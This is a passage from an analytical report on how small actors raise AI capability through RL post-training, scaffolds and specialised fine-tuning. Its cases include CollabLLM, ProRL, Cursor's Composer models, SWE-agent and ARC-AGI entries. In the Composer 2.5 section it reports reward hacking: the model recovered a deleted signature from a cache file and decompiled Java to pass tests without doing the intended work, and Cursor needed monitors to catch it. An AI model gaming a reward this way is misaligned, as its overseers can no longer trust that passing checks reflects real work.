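reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the final product with a reference, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The second term is a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, at a rate set by λ, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model acts as the judge and rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average over the simulated conversations that follow it. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

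In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately, but it assumes the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed, and the final code is wrong. The trained model asks about the details first. A judge that scored only the helpfulness of the immediate reply rated the untrained model's response higher because it looked more complete, but the conversation-level reward was much higher for the trained model's response.

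Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA. They used PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), not GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table compares three versions of the model: the original, the original with a prompt telling it to ask questions, and the one trained with DPO on live simulated conversations.

| Model | Documents (similarity to reference) | Code that passes tests | Maths problems solved | Interactivity on documents |
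|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| The same with a prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| After training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains were between two and four points, from a low baseline. Interactivity scores rose much more, but a language model assigned them, and the training reward had already included a language model's rating of nearly the same trait. The trained model may partly have learned to produce what such judges rate highly.

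The user study is better evidence because people judged the results. In it, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without being told which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. The study paid workers $10 a conversation, or roughly $2,000 in total.

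On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered clear questions directly only 72.3% of the time, down from 90.4% before training, so people who want quick answers to clear questions would be worse off with it. Some users in the study also complained of having to repeat themselves.

CollabLLM is only partly an example of work by a small actor. Four of its ten authors worked at Microsoft, five at Stanford and one at Georgia Tech, and the acknowledgements name no funder. A university group could afford the same kind of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it would need open weights or a service that hosts them.

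### Whether RL adds ability

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that RL only brings out what the base model can already do. If so, the company that paid for pretraining has set the limits, and small actors merely work within them. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

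pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k at a high k therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it does so.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If RL raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 roughly triples to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The model is now far more useful to anyone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem, which it used to solve occasionally.

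Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend what a model could solve, which fits the results from fine-tuning on R1's solutions.

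Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, though it may inflate some of the maths scores, because a model with 256 tries can guess a number. Yue and colleagues read through the reasoning on some of the hardest maths problems and found that most had at least one correct answer reached by correct reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes its tests.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier RL runs had been too short and too narrow to show what the method could do. They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as DeepScaleR and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model used in the drift penalty so that training could continue. The trained model almost always solved some logic puzzles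 that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

*ProRL* also partly supports Yue and colleagues' findings, since pass@128 stayed flat or fell on some maths benchmarks after training. The lasting gains came on tasks where the starting model had been weak, especially puzzles and code. This makes sense if pretraining and distillation had already covered school mathematics thoroughly but other areas thinly.

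Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offers evidence from a far larger model. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the average score and the best score out of K attempts both rose during RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions and not just favouring ones it could already produce. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed dozens of attempts to catch up, so a rise at a small K wouldn't contradict their findings. The tasks also included the company's private test, which outsiders can't rerun.

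Short runs on familiar material probably mostly make a model more reliable, while long runs on varied tasks can probably add new abilities. Reliability is valuable in itself because most users ask once and accept the answer. But the runs with the strongest evidence of new abilities are also the expensive ones. *ProRL* used about 16,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $24,000 to $48,000 at the rental prices that Denain and Wu use, to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

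### How Cursor trained Composer

Composer 2 is an example of what a well-funded outside company can do with an open-weight model. Cursor compared three Chinese models, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on their knowledge of code, ability to keep track of a long series of edits, and fit to Cursor's own codebase. It chose Kimi K2.5, partly because of how well it would run in production. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so running it takes much less compute than its full size suggests.

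Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a data mix that was mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. Cursor then fine-tuned the model briefly. To check that the extra pretraining would help, the team tried three amounts of it on a smaller Qwen model and gave each version the same RL run. The versions that had become better at predicting code went on to receive more reward.

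Cursor then ran RL in a close copy of its product, where the model worked on coding tasks with the same tools as the released version and a duplicate of Cursor's servers. The training used a version of GRPO, which compares several attempts at each task, with a correction that outside researchers had published. Unlike the LoRA projects, Cursor updated all the weights.

Correct code earned most of the reward, but Cursor also scored style and communication, and it penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Some of these rewards were repairs. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. A further penalty covers effort:

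C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while the 84 units between 15 and 99 add only 12. The model learns to handle easy requests quickly, where a user notices every delay, and can still work for a long time on hard ones.

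The table shows the percentage accuracy of Composer 2, its base model and two closed models from early 2026. Where two figures appear, the first comes from Cursor's own runs and the second is the developer's published score.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base model | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
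| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0* / 65.4 |

*This figure is not from Cursor's own runs. It is the official leaderboard score for Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Composer 2's improvement over its base model, Kimi K2.5, varied by test. It gained 25 points on CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark, and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in public projects, it gained almost 9 points over Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 but less than one point over Moonshot's own score for the model.

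One explanation is that Cursor trained the model for its own test. CursorBench tasks come from the company's engineers and run in the same software the model trained in, which gave Composer 2 an advantage over GPT-5.4 and Opus. Another is that the public tests miss much of what programmers do. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests, and its description is far shorter and vaguer. Both explanations could be true. A company that trains a model for its own users should expect the largest gain on those users' work, and that gain may or may not carry over to other software.

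Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same base model but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, a model deletes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it until the project's tests pass. Composer sometimes earned the reward without doing the programming that Cursor wanted to teach. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor needed monitoring software to catch these workarounds.

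The team also addressed a weakness of giving every token the same reward. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final score. The software inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to behave as if it had seen the hint.

Cursor reports these scores for the result, in per cent:

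| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 52.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3 | 79.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 61.6 to 64.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 59.2 to 64.3 |

Composer 2.5 matched Opus 4.7 on command-line tasks but was well behind GPT-5.5. Both rivals have since been succeeded by newer models, so these results don't show how Composer compares with the current frontier.

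### Who paid for what

When Composer 2 came out, Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of its total compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says on its product page that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the base model, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its own training used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5, nearly doubling.

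These shares allow a rough estimate of the cost. Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 builds on, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If this was 15% of the total, Cursor's 85% comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, that would cost $38 million, or between $20 million and $95 million across Denain and Wu's range. Including the further training that turned K2 into K2.5, the lower utilisation of RL and any failed experiments would raise the estimate, while accounting for Cursor's newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce it.

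So Cursor is small only compared with a frontier developer. The technical report lists 54 contributors, including Niklas Muennighoff of the s1 project, and the RL run used GPUs in three regions. Cursor's computing platform can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of a programmer's machine in a single cluster. The company also has data that no university can rent, from people's interactions with its editor. It uses those interactions as a reward signal and releases improved versions of the model several times a day.

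Open weights were still essential, because Cursor could not have updated every weight of a closed model. Cursor also had Moonshot's agreement. After reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX later bought, plans to move away from an open base model. It is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute.

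### Where RL stops being cheap

The first few points from RL cost much less than the last few. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ [1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B]

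C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, getting 80% of the possible gain takes four times C_mid, getting 90% takes nine times, and getting 95% takes 19 times.

Training recipes differ in how fast they improve a model and in the performance they can eventually reach, so one that leads early can finish behind. A group that can afford only short runs might therefore pick the wrong recipe. Curves fitted to the early part of a run can help somewhat, since in the paper they predicted the later part well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. That run alone would cost $150,000 to $300,000 at H100 prices, which is more than most university groups can afford.

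Reflection AI, a start-up that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has used RL at a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that the company trained its first model, Beam, with RL for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in nearly a million training environments, and the company says the model's scores were still rising when the run ended.

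Four weeks on that many chips is 7.1 million GPU-hours, about 440 times as many as *ProRL* used. Even at H100 prices, that would cost between $11 million and $21 million, and the GB300 is a much newer and faster chip. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes a deal under which Reflection pays SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing capacity, which covers far more than this one run.

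The RL run may well have cost more than Beam's pretraining. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), and the model uses 23 billion parameters for each token. The standard rule puts pretraining at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6.1 million H100-hours even at a poor 15% utilisation. The RL run used more hours than that, on faster chips. For DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, RL added little to the cost of pretraining. RL, like pretraining, can therefore now be a large expense that an outsider would struggle to match.

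Despite all that spending, Beam trails several other open-weight models. In Reflection's own results, Beam scored 80.1 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, behind three Chinese open-weight models, the best of which scored 90.6. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam came tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests.

Small actors can still use the training that Reflection paid for. The company released Beam's weights on October 16, 2026, and *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they came with code templates for fine-tuning and tools for measuring how a customised version's abilities and safeguards have changed. A group with a few thousand dollars can adapt a model already trained in a run that cost thousands of times as much. On the index scores alone, though, it would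 do better to start from one of the nine open-weight models ranked above Beam.

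## Software built around a model

A small actor can also improve the software around a model, called a scaffold or, by many researchers, a harness, without changing the model's weights. This requires no training, and paid API access to the model is often enough.

### One task, step by step

An early example comes from Princeton, where Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, described a scaffold for fixing bugs in software. One of their illustrations involves a 3,093-line file that solves equations. A run on a bug like that goes roughly as follows:

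1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of commands, and instructions to write a short thought followed by one command.
2. The model plans where to look and issues a search. The scaffold runs it and returns at most 50 matches. If there are more, it tells the model to search more narrowly.
3. The model opens a file, and the scaffold shows it up to 100 numbered lines at a time.
4. The model decides that the code should check whether all the powers in an equation are the same, and it rewrites lines 404 to 407. The scaffold checks the edit for syntax errors. If it finds any, it discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong, and the model tries again.
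5. The model runs the code, reads the output, and goes back to an earlier step if something is still wrong.
6. The model submits its fix.

Some scaffolds also run the whole task several times, then pick one of the finished fixes by testing them, taking a vote or having a model compare them.

Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent and with a plain command line. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs, the model solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the command line. The average cost of a solved task was only slightly higher with SWE-agent, at $1.67 compared with $1.46. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 12.47%. An older method, which retrieved the files most likely to be relevant and asked GPT-4 Turbo for a fix in a single attempt, solved 1.31%.

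Small details of the interface affected the score. Without the special editing command, it fell to 10.3%. A search tool that showed results one at a time scored 12.0%, lower than having no search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to step through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window. With 300 tasks, a gap of three or four points could be chance, but the drop from losing the editing command is less likely to be.

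The team capped spending at $4 per task, so a run over the full set cost at most about $9,200, which a university group can afford.

### Converting the gain into training compute

Seven points on one test are hard to compare with seven points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Let C be the compute that went into training a model, and C′ the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the added technique. Then

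compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that Meta researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, shows how the calculation works:

- Training its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.
- Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much.
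- Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so its compute-equivalent gain on those tests is more than 20.
- Fine-tuning used about 262 million tokens, which takes 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2.62 × 10⁸) ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.1% of pretraining.

On an H100 at $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, that fine-tuning would cost a little over $20, not counting the work of creating the training examples. But the gain depends heavily on the test. Toolformer beat a model with seven times its training compute on question answering, but showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Its base model and GPT-3 also came from different developers, so tools may not explain all of the gap.

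Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They analysed fourteen techniques from published papers, looking for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Such a comparison usually gives only a minimum for the gain. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer, compared with normal use |
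|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | No change |
| Including solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
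| A second model picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on one maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | No change |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | No change |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more people could extend frontier models this way than could train them. Their conclusion challenges the sceptic's view that only those who can pay for pretraining can raise capability.

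According to the survey, however, the gains are often narrow, while extra pretraining tends to help across the board. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. Nobody knew how large the gains would be when several techniques were combined, or how they would change as models grew. The survey's appendix found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting with newer models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studied pretraining methods, later treated the compute-equivalent gain as varying with scale, so a multiplier measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

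A scaffold can also fit its test too closely. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The scaffolds greatly improved its answers to 3,900 questions about what people know and believe. The best ones worked partly by turning regularities in the benchmark into fixed rules, which may help little elsewhere.

### Newer measurements

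By 2026, swapping one good coding scaffold for another usually made little difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down descendant of SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much results vary from run to run. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same share that changed when they reran the same scaffold.

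The choice of model mattered far more. Across scaffolds and runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15 of those 45 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and also found that scaffolds had small effects. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%.

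Other studies report very large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, and that the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points. These results are compatible with Liu and Han's if several well-suited scaffolds perform about equally well but a badly suited one can greatly lower a model's score. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

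Stronger models may also depend less on the scaffold, though the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published coding scores, which ranged across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds. The stronger models' results varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but this pattern nearly disappeared when only full marks counted.

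A small group would therefore gain little from building a slightly better general coding scaffold, and more from working on problems that existing scaffolds handle badly.

### One person at the top of a leaderboard

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. In each, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. On February 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced a score of 72.9% for a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was next with 54.2%, followed by Poetiq's entry, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 54.0%.

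The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle from three closed models: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from the puzzle written as text, some from a picture of it, and some from a program the model writes to transform the grid. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning side by side and pick the most promising answer and a second choice. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice 1, and the system submits the two answers with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

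Reading the reasoning helps because the most popular answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight agreed on a different wrong answer, and the judges picked the only one that was right. On the public version of the test, this method solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, and the judging made up only 13% of the cost.

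The official run cost $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so Land's system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the price. A full run on the 120 public puzzles cost about $2,400. That is cheap for a record, but Land worked on the system for several months, and the paper doesn't report the total cost of the development runs. Each headline score comes from a single run, because repeat runs would have cost too much.

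Land submitted the system on December 15, 2025, and notes that models released after that date had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. He expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, but to add less to what the best of them can do alone.

### Memory and the score on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can matter a great deal even at the frontier. ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the test, consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to learn the rules by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long. The second scaffold also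 cost less to run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning turned off, they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

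Land's system added a procedure that none of its models carried out alone. The ARC-AGI-3 changes mostly restored the conditions under which OpenAI had trained its models. Anyone who pays for OpenAI's API can use the same settings, but the preserved reasoning stays hidden, even from ARC Prize. The company that trains a model knows best which scaffold suits the model, which gives the company an advantage over outsiders.

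The size of that advantage varies. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can post-train other models, found that developers' own scaffolds consistently beat OpenCode with the same model, except with Claude Opus 4.5. In Liu and Han's coding tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about two points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in the other two.

### What open weights add

SWE-agent got its main results with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Land used three closed models. These cases show that a small actor can raise a model's performance without a frontier training budget, but the results didn't depend on open weights. Yang and colleagues also tried SWE-agent with open models, including Llama 3, and found them subpar as agents. Llama 3 could take in only 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a long series of commands and results.

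Open models have since become good enough to work in the same scaffolds, and having the weights offers at least three advantages.

One advantage of open weights is that a user with a local copy can keep a fixed version of a model and decide when to switch. Land warns that his results may be impossible to reproduce exactly, because the companies can change or withdraw the models and settings he used. The official run also had to use an OpenAI privacy mode that disabled tool calls, so his system lost some of its ability to test and correct programs. In Liu and Han's results, OpenCode solved the fewest of the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 19 compared with 21 to 23 in the other scaffolds. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's replacement for that model, OpenCode solved the most, 27 compared with 20 to 24. The first difference could easily be chance, but a scaffold that suits one version of a model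 may not suit the next.

With an open-weight model, the user can also see everything the model writes, including reasoning that a closed provider may hide. This helps a scaffold like Land's, which compares whole chains of reasoning.

The third is the freedom to train a model inside its scaffold, as Cursor did with Composer. This can make the model dependent on that scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while their base models varied much less.

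Training can also replace some of what a scaffold does. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that writes many solutions to a maths problem and repeatedly combines them. This setup scored 43.6% using 85 calls to the model. They then fine-tuned the same model on recordings of these runs to do all the work in a single response, and its score levelled off at about 36%. A higher LoRA rank added only 2.2 points, but starting from a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

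If a small group has open weights and the right to fine-tune them, it can likewise replace 85 calls to a small model with one call to a somewhat larger one. Otherwise, it has to keep paying for all 85 calls.

### When the frontier absorbs a scaffold

Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the model usually has to grow. Suppose the task is to determine whether a route connects two stations on a map. Inside a scaffold, the model only has to check whether one station links directly to another, while the scaffold records which stations it has visited and selects where to look next. A model that must answer the whole question at once, or after very little reasoning, has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute the answer. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) holds, no such model of practical size can answer correctly for every map.

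The proof covers an idealised case, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Same-sized models failed to match the scaffolds they learned from, while larger models succeeded. Models that wrote longer chains of reasoning also succeeded on an arithmetic task. Frontier developers keep building larger models that reason for longer, so they are well placed to train their models to do what others' scaffolds do.

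Something like this seems to have happened with coding. In 2024, SWE-agent scored seven points higher with its special commands than with a plain command line. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, yet on Liu and Han's larger task set its average score across four models was within 0.2 points of Claude Code's. Today's models apparently no longer need most of the help that GPT-4 Turbo needed. However, the models and tasks differ from those of 2024. Neither study shows that a developer learned this from SWE-agent, so this case doesn't count as documented uptake.

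A developer can also hire the scaffold's author. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, created OpenClaw, a personal agent that manages email, books restaurants and checks users in for flights. He says in trend's *Chancen der KI* that he built the first version in an hour. Willison dates its first published code to November 25, 2025, and reports that less than three months later it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, a measure of interest on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger had already sold a software company, so he could afford the project's losses, which Fortune (2026) puts at up to $10,000 a month.

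OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the developer of the AI agent OpenClaw, on February 15, 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenClaw would remain open source in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Altman also expected Steinberger's work to quickly become a core part of the company's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

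This is good evidence that OpenAI took up an outsider's work, because its chief executive linked the company's plans to it. But Exame's *Por que OpenAI, Apple e Meta estão de olho nos agentes pessoais* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't shown its personal agent by September 21. By then, Meta and SpaceXAI had released theirs and Apple was rebuilding Siri, so OpenAI might well have built one without Steinberger. The case also does little to support open weights, because OpenClaw's code is open but it is a scaffold with no weights of its own.

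Steinberger's reasons for joining OpenAI partly support the sceptic. Fortune reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also approached him, and that he chose OpenAI for access to the "latest toys" he needed to expand his idea. He had attracted both companies on a small budget, but he wanted a frontier developer's resources for the next stage. In TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he estimates that he used about $10 million worth of tokens in one month at OpenAI, at least a thousand times his monthly losses when he worked alone.

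## Specialised products: how long they stay ahead and whether they move the market

Most people will only come across a small actor's work as a product, such as a coding assistant or a tool for reviewing contracts. That product has to compete with general models that improve every few months. If it falls behind within a few months, its maker has little time to influence what people use.

The usual cautionary example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. Bloomberg had pretrained the model itself on about 570 billion tokens, roughly half of them financial text. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month. In later comparisons, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on several financial tests, including one that requires calculations from company reports. Bloomberg had unusually good data, but OpenAI had used roughly a hundred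 times as much compute.

Bloomberg had also paid for all the pretraining. A company that starts from open weights today gets a general model's abilities for free and can move to a better base model later, so it loses less when a general model overtakes its product.

### Tuning to a profession or to one firm

The law firm CMS notes in *Small but mighty* (2026) that general-purpose models have often overtaken specialised models for medicine, law and finance, as they did BloombergGPT. *Small but mighty* summarises a Financial Times article by Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic as *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* ("Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?"). According to the summary, tuning a model to a single firm may give a longer-lasting advantage than tuning it to a whole profession, because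 a frontier developer has no access to what the firm's staff know. The article gives one example from law and one from finance.

The legal example used a benchmark from Harvey, a legal software company. Each task contains a request from a senior lawyer, documents and a checklist written by experts. A system passes only if its work meets every item. Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting for open models, ran 100 of these tasks. It also fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the model's own successful attempts. The costs below are for running the 100 tasks.

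| System | Tasks passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6 after fine-tuning | 15 | $84 |
| GLM 5.1, an open model from Z.ai | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 as an adviser | 18 | $368 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |

The fine-tuned Kimi matched Opus at an eleventh of the cost. The figures are $84 and $954 for doing the work, though CMS assumed they referred to training a frontier model, where an eleventh of the cost would still be a large sum. A lead of one task in 100 is far too small to show which model is better, and even the rise from 11 to 15 could be chance, but the difference in cost is much too large to be.

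This was also tuning to a profession. A frontier developer could hire lawyers to write similar tasks. OpenAI has already done something similar in finance, hiring more than 100 former investment bankers in 2025 to train its financial products, according to Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026).

The finance example fits the argument better. Bridgewater, a very large hedge fund, wanted a model to pick out the documents its investors would find worth reading. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six such tasks, which the investors find trivial even though they struggle to explain how they decide. With a plain description of each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy. Prompts written by Bridgewater's experts raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation did not improve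 it further.

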